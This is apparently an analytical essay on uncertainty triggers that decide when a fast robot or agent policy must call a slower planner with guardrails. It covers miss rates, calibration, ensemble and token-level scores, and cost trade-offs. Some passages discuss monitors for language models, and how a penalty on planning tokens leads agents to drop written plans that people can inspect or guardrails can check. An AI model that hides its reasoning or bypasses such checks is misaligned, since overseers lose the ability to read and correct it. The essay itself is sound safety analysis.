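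The required detection rate at each decision can be lower when a danger develops over several decisions and planning at any one of them would prevent the accident. Suppose a robot is rolling towards a person and has three decisions at which it could still stop and plan. If the trigger misses 20% of the time at each decision and the misses are independent, the chance of missing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, which is within the 1% limit. A 20% miss rate also requires planning on only about 1.5% of decisions, compared with 25% for a single check with a 1% miss rate.

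But the same network computes all three trigger scores from nearly the same scene. Suppose 5% of dangers involve something the network never recognises, so the trigger misses them at all three decisions. Its average miss rate at each decision can still be 20%, but it now misses about 5.4% of dangers all three times, nearly seven times the 0.8% given by multiplying the three miss rates. If all misses were shared in this way, the overall miss rate would stay at 20% however many checks were added.

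Brown notes that adding layers of protection eases the requirement on each one, particularly if a failure in one doesn't cause a failure in another. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Under that definition, three readings of one trigger score would normally count as one check.

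Engineers can avoid the multiplication by measuring the miss rate over whole episodes. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) does this for a monitor that checks a language model's output at every step. It counts an unsafe output as missed only if the monitor never raises an alarm, so the measured rate already accounts for any correlation between steps.

Failures can also be correlated across the fleet, because every robot runs the same fast policy and the same trigger. An average of 0.2 catastrophes a year could mean one every five years, or ten in a single week once every 50 years. Both meet the budget, but a regulator may find the second far less acceptable.

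### Calibrating the threshold on dangerous examples

The calculations so far assume that the designers know how the scores of dangerous decisions are distributed. In practice, they have to estimate the distribution from examples labelled as dangerous. The obvious method is to set the threshold so that the trigger misses 1% of those examples.

Tong and colleagues show that this fails about half the time. They simulated 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 cases from two normal distributions two standard deviations apart. For each data set, they chose the threshold that kept the observed rate of the more serious error at or below 5%. The true rate exceeded 5% for about half of these thresholds, because a sample is about as likely to make a threshold look too good as too bad. Cross-validation, which checks the threshold on different parts of the data in turn, did no better.

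Their solution is to leave a safety margin based on ranks. For the fleet, engineers would set aside dangerous examples not used to train the trigger, sort them by trigger score and put the threshold at one of the lowest scores. A binomial formula shows how low the threshold must be for the true miss rate to stay within the limit with, say, 95% confidence. The method works with any trigger score and makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still uses it, with a default error limit of 10% and 90% confidence.

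*Conformal prediction* also uses ranks, but it offers a weaker guarantee from fewer examples. Luo and colleagues apply it to systems that warn a driver or robot operator of danger. Adapted to the fleet, their method has three steps:

1. Engineers collect M dangerous decisions and record the trigger score of each.
2. At each new decision, the robot compares the new score with the recorded ones.
3. The robot calls the planner unless the new score is lower than nearly all the recorded scores.

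Suppose the new decision is dangerous and comes from the same source as the M examples, so that every ordering of the M + 1 decisions is equally likely (*exchangeability*). The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to M + 1. If the robot skips planning only when the score is in the lowest share ε of ranks, the chance of a miss is at most ε + 1/(M + 1). The second term allows for the limited number of examples.

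For a 1% limit, M has to exceed 99, which is about ten years of the fleet's dangers. Luo and colleagues recommend about 50% more, or 149. With too few examples, their method triggers a warning every time. They also prove that any warning rule based only on the ranking of scores must produce false alarms in at least a fraction 1 − (1 + M)ε of safe situations, where ε is now the allowed miss rate. At a 1% limit, the fleet would have to plan on at least 89% of safe decisions with ten examples and at least 49% with 50, even if the trigger separated safe and dangerous decisions perfectly.

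The method uses only dangerous examples, so its guarantee doesn't depend on the base rate. This helps when such events are rare, because engineers can collect dangerous cases deliberately, without preserving their natural proportion, as long as the cases resemble the dangers the fleet will later meet.

### How well calibration worked in tests

Luo and colleagues tested the method on 952 recorded traffic scenes from Boston and Singapore. The program Trajectron++ predicted how nearby road users would move, and the warning system had to detect when one of them would come too close. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration, the miss rate stayed within the guaranteed limit, and the system generally raised false alarms in well under 1% of safe situations. Results were similar on a second driving data set with about 50 unsafe examples.

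The false-alarm rate is probably low partly because the score already relies on a traffic forecast. A trigger that must use much less compute than the planner may not be able to run such a forecast.

Their second experiment used a neural network's estimates of whether a robot would succeed in picking up an object. With a target of 5%, the system missed 5% of the grasps that would fail and raised false alarms on 11% of those that would succeed. With a target of 10%, it missed 10% and raised false alarms on 4%. When the researchers replaced the estimates with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the guarantee, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%. A buyer therefore has to check a trigger's call rate as well as its guaranteed miss rate.

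They acknowledge that the guarantee is less reassuring for a fleet owner than for a single driver, because it allows correlated misses. To check for such misses in practice, they shuffled the driving data 100 times, recalibrated each time and found that the miss rate varied little. But they had taken only one trajectory from each scene, and the shuffling mixed scenes from different times and places. The result is therefore weak evidence about a fleet in which hundreds of robots might meet the same unfamiliar situation on the same day.

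In July 2026, Schirmer and colleagues applied similar methods to language models. Their monitor raises an alarm as soon as a score from a separate model crosses a threshold. In the experiment on missed detections, they counted a wrong solution to a mathematics problem as an "unsafe" output. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, an older model that solved 26%. They calibrated the threshold only on wrong solutions.

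The miss rate stayed at the chosen level for both models, but low miss rates led to many false alarms, especially for Claude. The researchers know of no earlier monitoring tool for language models that guaranteed a limit on missed detections. The result supports the calibration method, but under much easier conditions than the fleet's. Claude made a mistake on one problem in ten, so the researchers could easily collect examples, while the fleet's dangers are 100 million times rarer.

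### The difference between 99 examples and 299

The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the sets of examples the engineers might have collected, but a real fleet has only one set and one threshold. If the engineers set the threshold at the lowest score among 99 dangerous examples, the miss rate would average 1% over many such sets. But their particular threshold has a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) of a true miss rate above 1%, and a 14% chance of one above 2%.

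Schirmer and colleagues therefore offer two versions of their method. One controls the average miss rate, and the other controls the miss rate with a chosen level of confidence. They suggest the second when a single failure does serious harm and enough examples are available. A catastrophe meets the first condition, but catastrophes are rare, so enough examples are hard to collect.

Tong and colleagues give the smallest number of examples that their ranking method needs. To keep the miss rate below α with confidence 1 − δ, the number n has to satisfy

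(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

If the threshold is already fixed, a trigger that misses at least 1% of dangers has at most a 0.99ⁿ chance of catching n independent dangers in a row. This chance first falls below 5% at n = 299. Certifying a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence therefore takes at least 299 dangerous examples, and the trigger must catch all of them. If it misses one, certification takes at least 473 examples in total, with no other misses.

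Luo and colleagues overstate the conformal method's advantage over high-confidence certification. They use a general inequality that covers any observed miss rate, under which the number of examples required for certification grows with 1/α². For the fleet, that is about 15,000 examples. If the trigger misses none of the catastrophes it is tested on, the exact calculation requires only 299.

At ten dangers a year, the fleet would still need about thirty years to collect 299 examples. Accepting a 5% miss rate would reduce that to 59 examples, which would take six years, but the fleet would then expect 0.6 catastrophes a year, three times the number it tolerates. Tightening the limit on the miss rate to 0.1% would require 2,995 examples and about 300 years. Testing separate limits for warehouses and streets would take about sixty years, because each has only five dangers a year.

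Recordings of safe decisions can't replace the missing examples. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) explains that the training data affect how well the score separates the two classes, but the guarantee depends on the number of held-out examples from the class that the trigger must not miss. Billions of safe decisions could help engineers build a better trigger with fewer false alarms, but they wouldn't count toward the 299.

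Tong and colleagues had a milder version of this shortage when they tried to predict state-led mass killings. Only 60 of their 6,365 observations came before a killing began. With their best classifier, they suggested a 20% limit on missed killings, at 90% confidence, for users willing to accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases. Holding out half of the 60 examples leaves 30, too few to support a limit below about 7% at that confidence, however good the classifier is.

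The fleet's thirty-year estimate also assumes that its robots keep the same fast policy. Whether a decision counts as dangerous depends on what the current fast policy would do. When engineers discover a dangerous decision, they will usually retrain the policy to handle it, so the example no longer counts. Retraining may also create new dangers elsewhere. Unless the engineers can use artificial dangerous examples, they would have to leave known faults uncorrected for decades to finish collecting examples.

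## What uncertainty scores measure and which dangers they miss

So far, we have assumed that the fleet's trigger score separates dangerous decisions from safe ones by three standard deviations. The scores in common use measure how much several networks disagree, how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions, the probability a language model gave its own output, or how far a situation lies from the training data. None of these measures danger directly, but designers hope that such a score rises when the fast policy is about to cause a catastrophe.

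Researchers often grade these scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. In the normal model, a gap of three standard deviations between the average scores of bad and good cases gives an AUROC of about 0.98.

### Disagreement in an ensemble

An *ensemble* is a set of networks, often five, trained on the same task from different random starting points. Each network proposes an action, and the variance of the proposals serves as the trigger score. Jutras-Dubé, Zhang and Bera (2024), in *Adaptive Planning with Generative Models under Uncertainty*, use a version with two parts:

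u = (1/M) Σ σ²ₘ + Var(a₁, …, a_M).

Here M is the number of networks, aₘ is the action that network m proposes, and σ²ₘ is that network's estimate of the noise in its answer. The first part is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data and can't be removed by adding more data. The second is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from what the networks haven't learned. It tends to rise where training examples are sparse, because the data there does little to make the networks' answers agree.

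The planner is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a sequence of 100 future states by running a large network 100 times. An ensemble of small networks then converts the sequence into actions. The system follows its plan until u reaches a fixed threshold or the plan runs out, then makes a new one.

The tests used two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker, with three training data sets for each. In Hopper's best case, the system skipped the planner on 93% of steps and scored 109.1, compared with 110.0 for planning at every step. A run of 1,000 steps took under 25 seconds instead of more than 23 minutes. The method did worse on other data sets. On one it skipped only 17% of planning calls, and on another it skipped 77% but its score fell from 74.5 to 52.5. A simpler variant that used only the second part of the formula avoided both problems.

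The researchers picked a separate threshold for each data set to balance performance and time. They describe the threshold as a trade-off between efficiency and safety, but they measured average reward over 50 simulated runs per task. At 1,000 steps a run, that is at most 50,000 decisions per task, far too few to expect to encounter a danger that occurs once in a billion decisions.

The ensemble needed little computation and storage here because its networks were tiny. Each member adds its own computation and storage, so an ensemble of large networks needs more of both. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that running the members in parallel saves time but not total computation.

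The same paper identifies a more serious weakness. Measuring disagreement involves no direct comparison with the training data, and networks that have converged on similar solutions can agree closely on a wrong answer. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines "average wrong agreement" as the share of comparisons, across every pair of networks and every test case, in which both networks give the same wrong answer. In the paper's worked example, five networks and three cases give 30 comparisons, of which 12 are wrong agreements, or 40%. Engineers can calculate this only for cases where they already know the right answer.

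### Entropy of the action distribution

Many fast policies assign a probability P(a|s) to each action a in state s. The entropy of that distribution is

H = −Σ P(a|s) log P(a|s).

Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when every action is equally likely. With two actions, the maximum is 0.693. Entropy takes almost no extra computation because the policy has already produced the probabilities. It rises when several actions seem about equally good, which may be harmless, as when a robot could pass a pillar on either side.

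*Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance through Uncertainty-Based Adaptive Planning with Diffusion* (2024) combines entropy with an ensemble by averaging the action probabilities of several networks and taking the entropy of the average. This score rises if each network spreads its probability over several actions or if the networks give high probability to different actions. That system, too, makes a new plan when its score passes a set threshold.

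### Confident but wrong

A single policy's entropy can stay low while the policy fails. Li's *RSCA* demonstrates this with CartPole, a simulated task in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A controller trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for training a single policy, scored 480 at normal gravity (9.8 m/s²) but 120 when gravity was raised to 15 m/s². A planner running at every step still scored 450 at that gravity, so the task remained manageable.

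Li reports that SAC's entropy was about 0.01 as its performance fell. With two actions, that means about 99.9% of the probability was on one of them. A trigger based on this entropy would have had almost no reason to call the planner. (Li's text describes the loss of performance as 20–30%, but the CartPole scores show a 75% drop.)

Li's own system, RSCA, uses a different score. Five networks each predict how the state will change after an action, and the score U is the size of their disagreement, averaged over several candidate actions. The planner was inactive in normal conditions and ran 60% of the time after conditions changed. On MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, RSCA performed as well as a system that planned at every step, while planning about 60% of the time.

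When Li used entropy as the trigger instead, the system stayed in planning mode for 99.5% of episodes. The partly trained fast policy had nearly maximum entropy everywhere, so the system kept calling the planner. The policy therefore got little practice, and its entropy stayed high. Besides causing this needless planning, entropy gave no warning when the policy was well trained.

RSCA also smooths its trigger. Instead of calling the planner as soon as U passes a threshold, it gradually adjusts α, the probability of planning:

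α[t] = 0.9 α[t−1] + 0.1 × S(10(U − 0.5)),

where S is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. With noisy readings, smoothing reduced the number of switches between modes from 25 per episode to one. But after a sudden jump in U, α takes about seven steps to pass one half. At the highest gravity, 20% of episodes failed with smoothing and none failed without it, although another passage in the paper puts the extra failures at about 3%.

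Li estimates that the ensemble takes 85,000 arithmetic operations per step, including its continued training, compared with 2,100 for the fast policy and 450,000 for the planner. At the same ratio of ensemble to planner computation, the hypothetical fleet, which pays one cent per planning call, would spend about $19 million a year on its trigger even if it never planned.

These experiments support using ensemble disagreement rather than a single policy's entropy, but only for a conspicuous change. Stronger gravity affects every step, whereas the fleet's dangers are isolated events in otherwise normal conditions. Li also proves that ensemble variance is a consistent estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The proof treats the networks as independent draws from all the models that training could have produced and shows that the variance approaches the true spread of those models, which is zero if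 they all make the same mistake.

### Token-level confidence in language-model agents

A language model writes text as a series of *tokens*, or word fragments, and assigns a probability to each. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested whether these probabilities can reveal mistakes in function calls, the commands an agent issues to other software. Some such commands are irreversible, like transferring money or deleting data. The simplest score adds up the improbability of the tokens:

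score = −Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens).

Other versions use the average or the single least likely token. All of them rise when the model had plausible alternatives for a function's name or one of its arguments, and the sum also tends to rise with length. Computing them requires only the pass that writes the command. Semantic entropy took more computation because the model had to write ten more answers. Equivalent answers were then grouped, and the score measured how widely the answers were spread over the groups.

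Averaged over eight models, the AUROC on the combined tasks was 0.76 for the simple sum, 0.72 for semantic entropy, and 0.61 for a count of the tokens. In the normal model, 0.76 corresponds to a separation of about one standard deviation, so a 1% miss rate would require planning on 91% of decisions. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. The test counted every incorrect call equally, whether or not it would have done harm.

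Uncertainty scores can also miss failures in long tasks. *TRACER* (2026) notes that token-level confidence can stay high while an agent is stuck in a loop or misusing its tools. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), entropy often fell after an agent received a tool's output, whether its final answer was right or wrong, and some long failed attempts had low average entropy throughout.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The confidence that agents stated when asked didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a task. They add that some uncertainty lies in the tools and the environment, and examining the model can't measure it. For example, if a bank's server returns an outdated balance, an agent might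 order a disastrous transfer while assigning nearly 100% probability to every token.

### Distance from the training data

The last kind of score compares the present situation with the training data. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, usually in its squared form:

D = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m).

Here x is a list of numbers describing the situation, m is the average of such lists in the training data, and S is their covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. A deviation raises the score more if the training data varied little in that direction. Once engineers have stored m and S⁻¹, calculating the score takes little computation. Another method estimates how densely the training examples lie around x and gives a high score where they are sparse. It can handle more complicated patterns but needs a lot of computation when x contains many numbers.

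Mahalanobis distance can detect inputs for which a classifier's confidence is badly misleading. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes a test with images altered slightly to make classifiers confident in the wrong answer. For the largest alterations, a score based on the classifier's confidence detected altered images with an AUROC of 0.023, far worse than guessing, because the classifier was nearly always more confident about the altered images than about the originals. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.88. But for detecting unfamiliar photographs of house numbers, both scores had an AUROC of 0.89.

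Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. They introduced nine faults, including noisy sensors, a stuck engine control and altered dynamics, and checked whether each detector's score rose. Four of the detectors performed as follows, on average:

| Score | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of faulty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.65 | 74% of normal steps |
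| Ensemble disagreement | 0.72 | 64% |
| Density of training data | 0.73 | 61% |
| Error in predicting the next state | 0.87 | 38% |

The best of these scores compares the predicted next state with the real one, so it is available only after the robot has acted. It could trigger planning at the next decision, but that would be too late if the first action caused a catastrophe.

The averages also hide large differences between faults. The density score detected an abrupt shift in all the sensor readings almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. These results come from one policy in one environment, which Mittag and colleagues used to demonstrate their benchmark, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

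### Familiar dangers

All these tests leave a gap between being unusual, or even wrong, and being dangerous. A kitchen robot could meet any of four combinations:

| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | The usual pan on the usual route. The score is low, and the fast policy handles it. | The usual pan, full of boiling water, with a handle that has worked loose inside. The score is low, and the robot spills the water. |
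| **Unfamiliar** | New purple floor tiles. The score is high, and the planning call is a false alarm. | A toddler on a toy tractor. The score is high, and the planner can stop the robot. |

Uncertainty scores help with the toddler and waste some planning on the tiles. They do nothing about the loose handle.

One of the lander faults similarly replaced each sensor reading with one from up to ten steps earlier. The old readings were all normal, so scores based on distance or density couldn't detect the fault. Even the best detector had an AUROC of only 0.70, and catching 95% of the faulty steps meant false alarms on 85% of normal ones. On a real robot, a delayed camera image could show an empty path after someone had stepped into it.

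If familiar dangers have the same distribution of scores as safe decisions, the trigger catches them at the same rate as it calls the planner on safe decisions. The fleet that plans on 25% of decisions would miss 75% of its familiar dangers. To catch 99% of them, it would have to plan on 99% of decisions, which would cost $99 million a year.

Even a small share of familiar dangers greatly raises the call rate needed to stay within a miss budget. For a 1% miss rate, the required call rate rises from 25% to 37% if 1% of the fleet's dangers are familiar, and to 80% if 5% are. A danger that makes the policy more confident than usual, like the altered images, would be even harder to catch.

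### How training on plans can hide a danger

LeCun's proposal to train the fast policy on the planner's actions would make many situations safer, but it could also remove the disagreement that a trigger relies on. Suppose a robot passes the same doorway 100,000 times in training, and the fast policy's description of the scene is the same each time. The planner chooses a speed of 1 m/s every time except one, when it predicts a collision and stops.

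If training minimises the squared difference from the planner's speed, the best single prediction is the planner's average speed, 0.99999 m/s. Every network in an ensemble trained on these plans will learn roughly that speed, so their disagreement will be close to zero. The aleatoric part of Jutras-Dubé's formula will also be tiny, because the planner's choices have a variance of only 0.00001, or a standard deviation of about 3 millimetres per second. The robot will drive into the collision at practically full speed with a very low trigger score. Further training on the same plans would reduce the disagreement without changing the action. This is deduced from how such training works and is not an experimental result.

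Training also changes the mix of dangers that remain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fleet faces 95 unfamiliar dangers and five familiar ones, and that the trigger misses 1% of the unfamiliar dangers and 75% of the familiar ones. On average, it misses 4.7 of the 100. If training then makes the fast policy safe in 80 of the unfamiliar situations, 20 dangers remain, and the trigger misses 3.9 of them on average. The fleet is a little safer, but the trigger's miss rate has risen from about 5% to about 20%. An engineer who applied the old miss rate to the 20 remaining dangers would expect 0.9 catastrophes, less than a quarter of the true figure.

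### The coupling lemma

Qian generalizes the problem of familiar dangers. He considers a system whose perception reduces each real situation x to a simplified description φ(x), giving some different situations the same description. A detector that receives only φ(x) must respond identically to situations that share a description.

Take a group of safe cases and a group of fatal cases that have the same distribution of descriptions. The *coupling lemma* states that the detector lets the fast policy act equally often in both groups:

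P(act | safe group) = P(act | fatal group).

The left side is the rate of useful fast action, and the right side is the rate of fatal misses.

The detector's choice depends on x only through φ(x), so the chance that it permits action depends only on how the descriptions are distributed. That distribution is the same in both groups, so the chance is the same too. If a robot's vision system gives open doorways and closed glass doors the same description, a trigger that lets the robot drive through 99% of doorways will also let it drive into 99% of glass doors. Moving the threshold changes both percentages equally.

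Real descriptions will rarely match exactly, so Qian adds a version for near matches. The two rates can differ by at most τ, the total variation distance between the two distributions of descriptions. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If τ is 0.05 for doorways and glass doors, a trigger that misses at most 1% of glass doors will skip planning for at most 6% of doorways.

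He also proves that once the loss from a catastrophe is large enough, the policy with the best worst case never lets the fast policy act alone in these matching cases. Knowing how common the fatal cases are doesn't help, because it doesn't reveal which cases they are. This is consistent with Chow's rule, under which a fleet with an uninformative score plans on all such cases or on none.

### What a separate detector needs

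Qian argues that the lemma does not apply to a detector that does not share the fast policy's deficiency and receives information that the policy's perception has discarded. Such a detector could let the robot through every doorway and stop it at every glass door. Whether it is worth using still depends on its error rates and the resources it needs to run.

A second network isn't necessarily separate in this sense. If the fast policy's vision system discards a faint reflection in the glass, a detector working from the original camera image could still use it. If the camera recorded no sign of the glass, the detector needs another sensor, and so does a separate check that runs on every action. In LeCun's design, the fast policy and the planner start from the same description of the state, so the planner might not detect the glass door either.

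Qian cites contrary evidence from Geifman and El-Yaniv, who found in 2019 that a detector sharing a classifier's internal description can outperform an independent one. He replies that their result concerns average performance on ordinary data, while his concerns the worst case. Both results can be true, because shared information may be very good for detecting common mistakes and useless for a particular rare one.

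The lemma comes from a preprint by a single author, but the proof is short enough to check. The larger results depend more on their assumptions. They treat decisions as independent, so they don't cover clusters of catastrophes, and they assume an opponent who chooses the mix of cases only once. The preprint's method for training a separate detector relies on people to list the fatal categories correctly, and the detector would miss a fatal case filed under a safe category. The practical example is a protocol design, with no data from use.

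The preprint also leaves open how often real fast policies confuse safe cases with fatal ones. For a known danger, engineers could test this by training a classifier to tell the two apart using only the fast policy's description of the scene. If the classifier succeeded on new examples, the description would still contain the information needed to distinguish them. But training it would require labelled examples of that danger, and the fleet encounters only ten dangers of any kind in a year.

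## How the cost of planning pushes the threshold up

A trigger with a weak score can still catch nearly every danger if the system plans on most of its decisions, but each planning call takes time and costs money. The operator sees the bill right away, while the harm from planning less may take decades to appear. This can lead operators to set a planning budget first and accept whatever miss rate results. Some recent methods for language-model agents and simulated robots include the cost of computing in the trigger itself.

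### Thresholds fitted to a compute budget

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent two language models. A small, cheap model reasons about the situation and proposes each action. If its uncertainty about the action exceeds a threshold, a large, expensive model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead. The large model fills the planner's role as the slower, more reliable system that is too expensive to use at every step. It isn't a planner in LeCun's sense, however, because it has no guardrails and doesn't search through predicted outcomes.

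The researchers chose a target of five large-model calls per episode (one attempt at a task). They ran the small model alone for 100 episodes, recorded its uncertainty at every step, and set the threshold at the value that the uncertainty exceeded about five times per episode. This procedure uses no information about which actions were wrong, so it would give the same threshold whether the actions below it were harmless or fatal.

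On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the small model Qwen3-80B succeeded in 68.3% of 400 episodes. When it could call GPT-5.2, which it did on about 15% of steps, it succeeded in 80.8%. GPT-5.2 alone succeeded in 78.3%, a difference within the margin of error. With Qwen3-480B as the large model instead, the success rate was 79.0%, compared with 79.3% for Qwen3-480B alone, and the whole test cost $15.39 instead of $52.44.

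That is a good result on household tasks for anyone paying by the token, but it depends rather little on the trigger. When the researchers called GPT-5.2 about as often but at random steps, the agent still succeeded in 77.0% of episodes. On MiniGrid, where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the two-model agent succeeded in 95% of episodes and GPT-5.2 alone in 99%, so the two-model agent failed five times as often.

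Piatrashyn and colleagues also checked how well each uncertainty score separated good steps from bad ones, using GPT-5.2 as the judge. The best score had an AUROC of 0.71, and perplexity, the score behind the success rates above, had 0.68. In the normal model used for the hypothetical fleet, an AUROC of 0.71 means that the average scores of good and bad steps are about 0.8 standard deviations apart. If errors were rare, a system using such a score to trigger planning would miss about 60% of them when it planned on 15% of decisions. To miss only 1%, it would have to plan on 94% of decisions.

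The last two figures are illustrative, not findings about ReDAct, whose errors were common. GPT-5.2 judged 856 of the 2,411 steps to be wrong, usually because the agent was repeating itself or wandering. An agent can miss most errors of this kind and still finish the task, because it can recover from mistakes such as looking in the same empty drawer twice.

The timing of the calls matters more for safety. On ALFWorld they came mostly late in an episode, which the researchers attribute to the small model growing more uncertain as it "digs itself deeper" into a bad course of action. Late help is still useful in a search of the kitchen, but if the first mistake is catastrophic, a trigger that responds to its consequences acts too late. The paper gives stepping onto a lava tile as an example of an irreversible mistake, but neither of its tests measured such mistakes separately.

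With GPT-5.2 as the large model, the threshold led to about 3.6 calls per ALFWorld episode instead of the planned five, because the large model's actions changed the situations the small model faced next. The researchers suggest doing a warm-up run with both models and adjusting the threshold until the average number of calls matches the plan.

It would be dangerous for an operator to go further and keep adjusting the threshold in use to hold the cost of planning constant. Suppose the fleet's trigger scores for safe and dangerous decisions are three standard deviations apart on average, and it plans on 5% of decisions, which means missing 8.8% of dangers. A snowstorm then raises every score by one standard deviation. With a fixed threshold, the fleet would plan on 26% of decisions and miss 0.9% of dangers. If the operator instead raised the threshold to keep planning at 5% of decisions, the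 fleet would still miss 8.8% of dangers, in weather that probably makes them more common.

### Triggers that learn the price of planning

A designer can also let the agent learn how much planning is worth, without fixing how often it plans. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) do this with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn the highest reward. Their agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal quickly. Each action takes one unit of time, and computing a plan that covers k steps takes another k/2 units.

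The fast policy is an ensemble of four networks trained to copy a planner on half of the tasks. A separate network, the meta-policy, chooses whether to use the fast policy or call the planner for a short, medium or long plan. Its inputs are the ensemble's uncertainty, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, plus the same information from the three decisions before. It serves the same purpose as a threshold on a single score, but its choice depends on all of these inputs.

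The researchers tested it in five simulated environments. In Box Push the agent pushes boxes onto targets, in DoorKey it fetches a key and opens a door, and in Fetch it moves a robot arm around obstacles. In Maze it finds a route on a grid, and in Navigation it finds one in continuous space. The table gives the average time cost of an episode, so lower is better.

| Environment | Learned trigger | Fast policy only | Best fixed length of plan | Share of choices in which the learned trigger used the fast policy |
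|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 | 44% |
| DoorKey | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 | 24% |
| Fetch | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 51% |
| Navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 20% |

The learned trigger beat every fixed strategy in every environment, by a lot in Box Push and Fetch and by very little in Navigation. Removing the uncertainty score raised the average cost from 24.1 to 36.8, and removing the history raised it to 43.5. The history probably helps the agent notice that it isn't making progress, but this warning too comes after some time has been lost.

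When Labiosa and Hanna raised the penalty for planning, the agent used its fast policy more, even in some unfamiliar situations where that policy chose poor actions. This was correct given its reward, because following a clumsy route took less time than working out a good one. Under Chow's rule, the threshold would also rise if c rose and the loss stayed the same.

In a further experiment, run in Box Push, DoorKey and Maze, the fast policy kept learning from the planner's actions while the meta-policy learned when to plan. During training, the four networks came to agree, the meta-policy called the planner less often, and all three agents ended up using only the fast policy. The paper describes this as the optimal strategy, and it may well be for these tasks.

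If a system's guardrails run only inside the planner, the same end state would mean that no action is ever checked. Low disagreement wouldn't show that this was safe, since the doorway robot from the previous section would have almost no disagreement and still drive into a collision.

Neither ReDAct nor *When to Plan* tests rare catastrophes. Labiosa and Hanna gave their planner a perfect model of the world. Box Push was their only environment where a mistake could be impossible to undo, but a box stuck in a corner only wasted the agent's time. They repeated the training 30 times and tested each trained trigger on 300 episodes, so each environment had 9,000 test episodes. A danger that occurs once in a billion decisions would almost certainly not have appeared.

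The same problem would arise in training. An agent that learns over a million decisions has a 0.1% chance of encountering such a danger even once. In the other 99.9% of cases, the learned trigger would be identical to one built for a world without catastrophes, however large a penalty the designers put in the reward. The designers would have to add artificial dangers to the training, and the trigger would then be based on the dangers they had thought of.

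### When less planning gives better results

There is also evidence that too much planning can make an agent perform worse. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a plan at every step, at regular intervals or never. They tested the model in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and on a task where it had to find a way through a graph while seeing only the nearby part. In both, the model did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency. In the graph task, it doubled back most often when it planned at every step, which suggests that it kept abandoning one plan for another.

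The paper divides the cost of planning into three parts: the computation, the delay, and the instability that comes from replanning too often with imperfect plans. Its training method directly penalizes only the computation, by subtracting an amount from the task's reward at each step for any planning tokens the agent has written. Delay had no effect because the games paused while the agent was thinking. Instability had no separate penalty, but the agent learned about it through lower scores.

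As the researchers penalized planning more heavily, their agents wrote fewer and shorter plans without losing much performance. The researchers suggest that a well-trained agent learns to plan inside the network, without needing to write the plan down. One trained agent with 8 billion parameters slightly outscored an untrained model with 70 billion (0.387 against 0.379) while producing 85% fewer tokens.

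This is a serious argument against planning at every decision. For the hypothetical fleet, instability would count as part of h, along with the harm from delay, and it would raise the best threshold even if computing were free. But the evidence concerns plans that a language model writes for itself and then follows. A planner that only checks a proposed action, and otherwise leaves the current plan alone, wouldn't necessarily cause instability.

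Paglieri and colleagues also found a use for written plans that their scores didn't capture. When a person wrote plans for the trained agent, it finished Crafter, which no agent managed alone. They call explicit planning indispensable for interpretability and control. If an agent absorbs its planning and stops writing it out, people can't read or correct the plan, and a guardrail that needs a prediction to evaluate can't check it. A penalty on planning tokens rewards the agent for leaving out the written plans that people can inspect.

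### The implied price of a catastrophe

With trigger scores three standard deviations apart, the hypothetical fleet has to plan on 25% of decisions to stay within its limit of 0.2 catastrophes a year. A manager who finds $25 million a year too expensive could choose any of the lower rows in this table. All the figures are invented or calculated from invented ones.

| Call rate | Deliberation threshold | Miss rate | Expected catastrophes a year | Yearly cost of planning | Implied price of a catastrophe |
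|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.67 | 1.0% | 0.20 | $25 million | $120 million |
| 15% | 1.04 | 2.5% | 0.35 | $15 million | $41 million |
| 10% | 1.28 | 4.3% | 0.53 | $10 million | $19 million |
| 5% | 1.64 | 8.8% | 0.97 | $5 million | $6.5 million |
| 1% | 2.33 | 25% | 2.6 | $1 million | $850,000 |

Cutting the call rate from 25% to 5% saves $20 million a year and raises the expected number of catastrophes from 0.2 to about 0.97 a year. The last column gives the loss per catastrophe at which each threshold is optimal under Chow's rule, which is about $6.5 million for a call rate of 5%. A manager who thinks a catastrophe is worse than that should plan more often.

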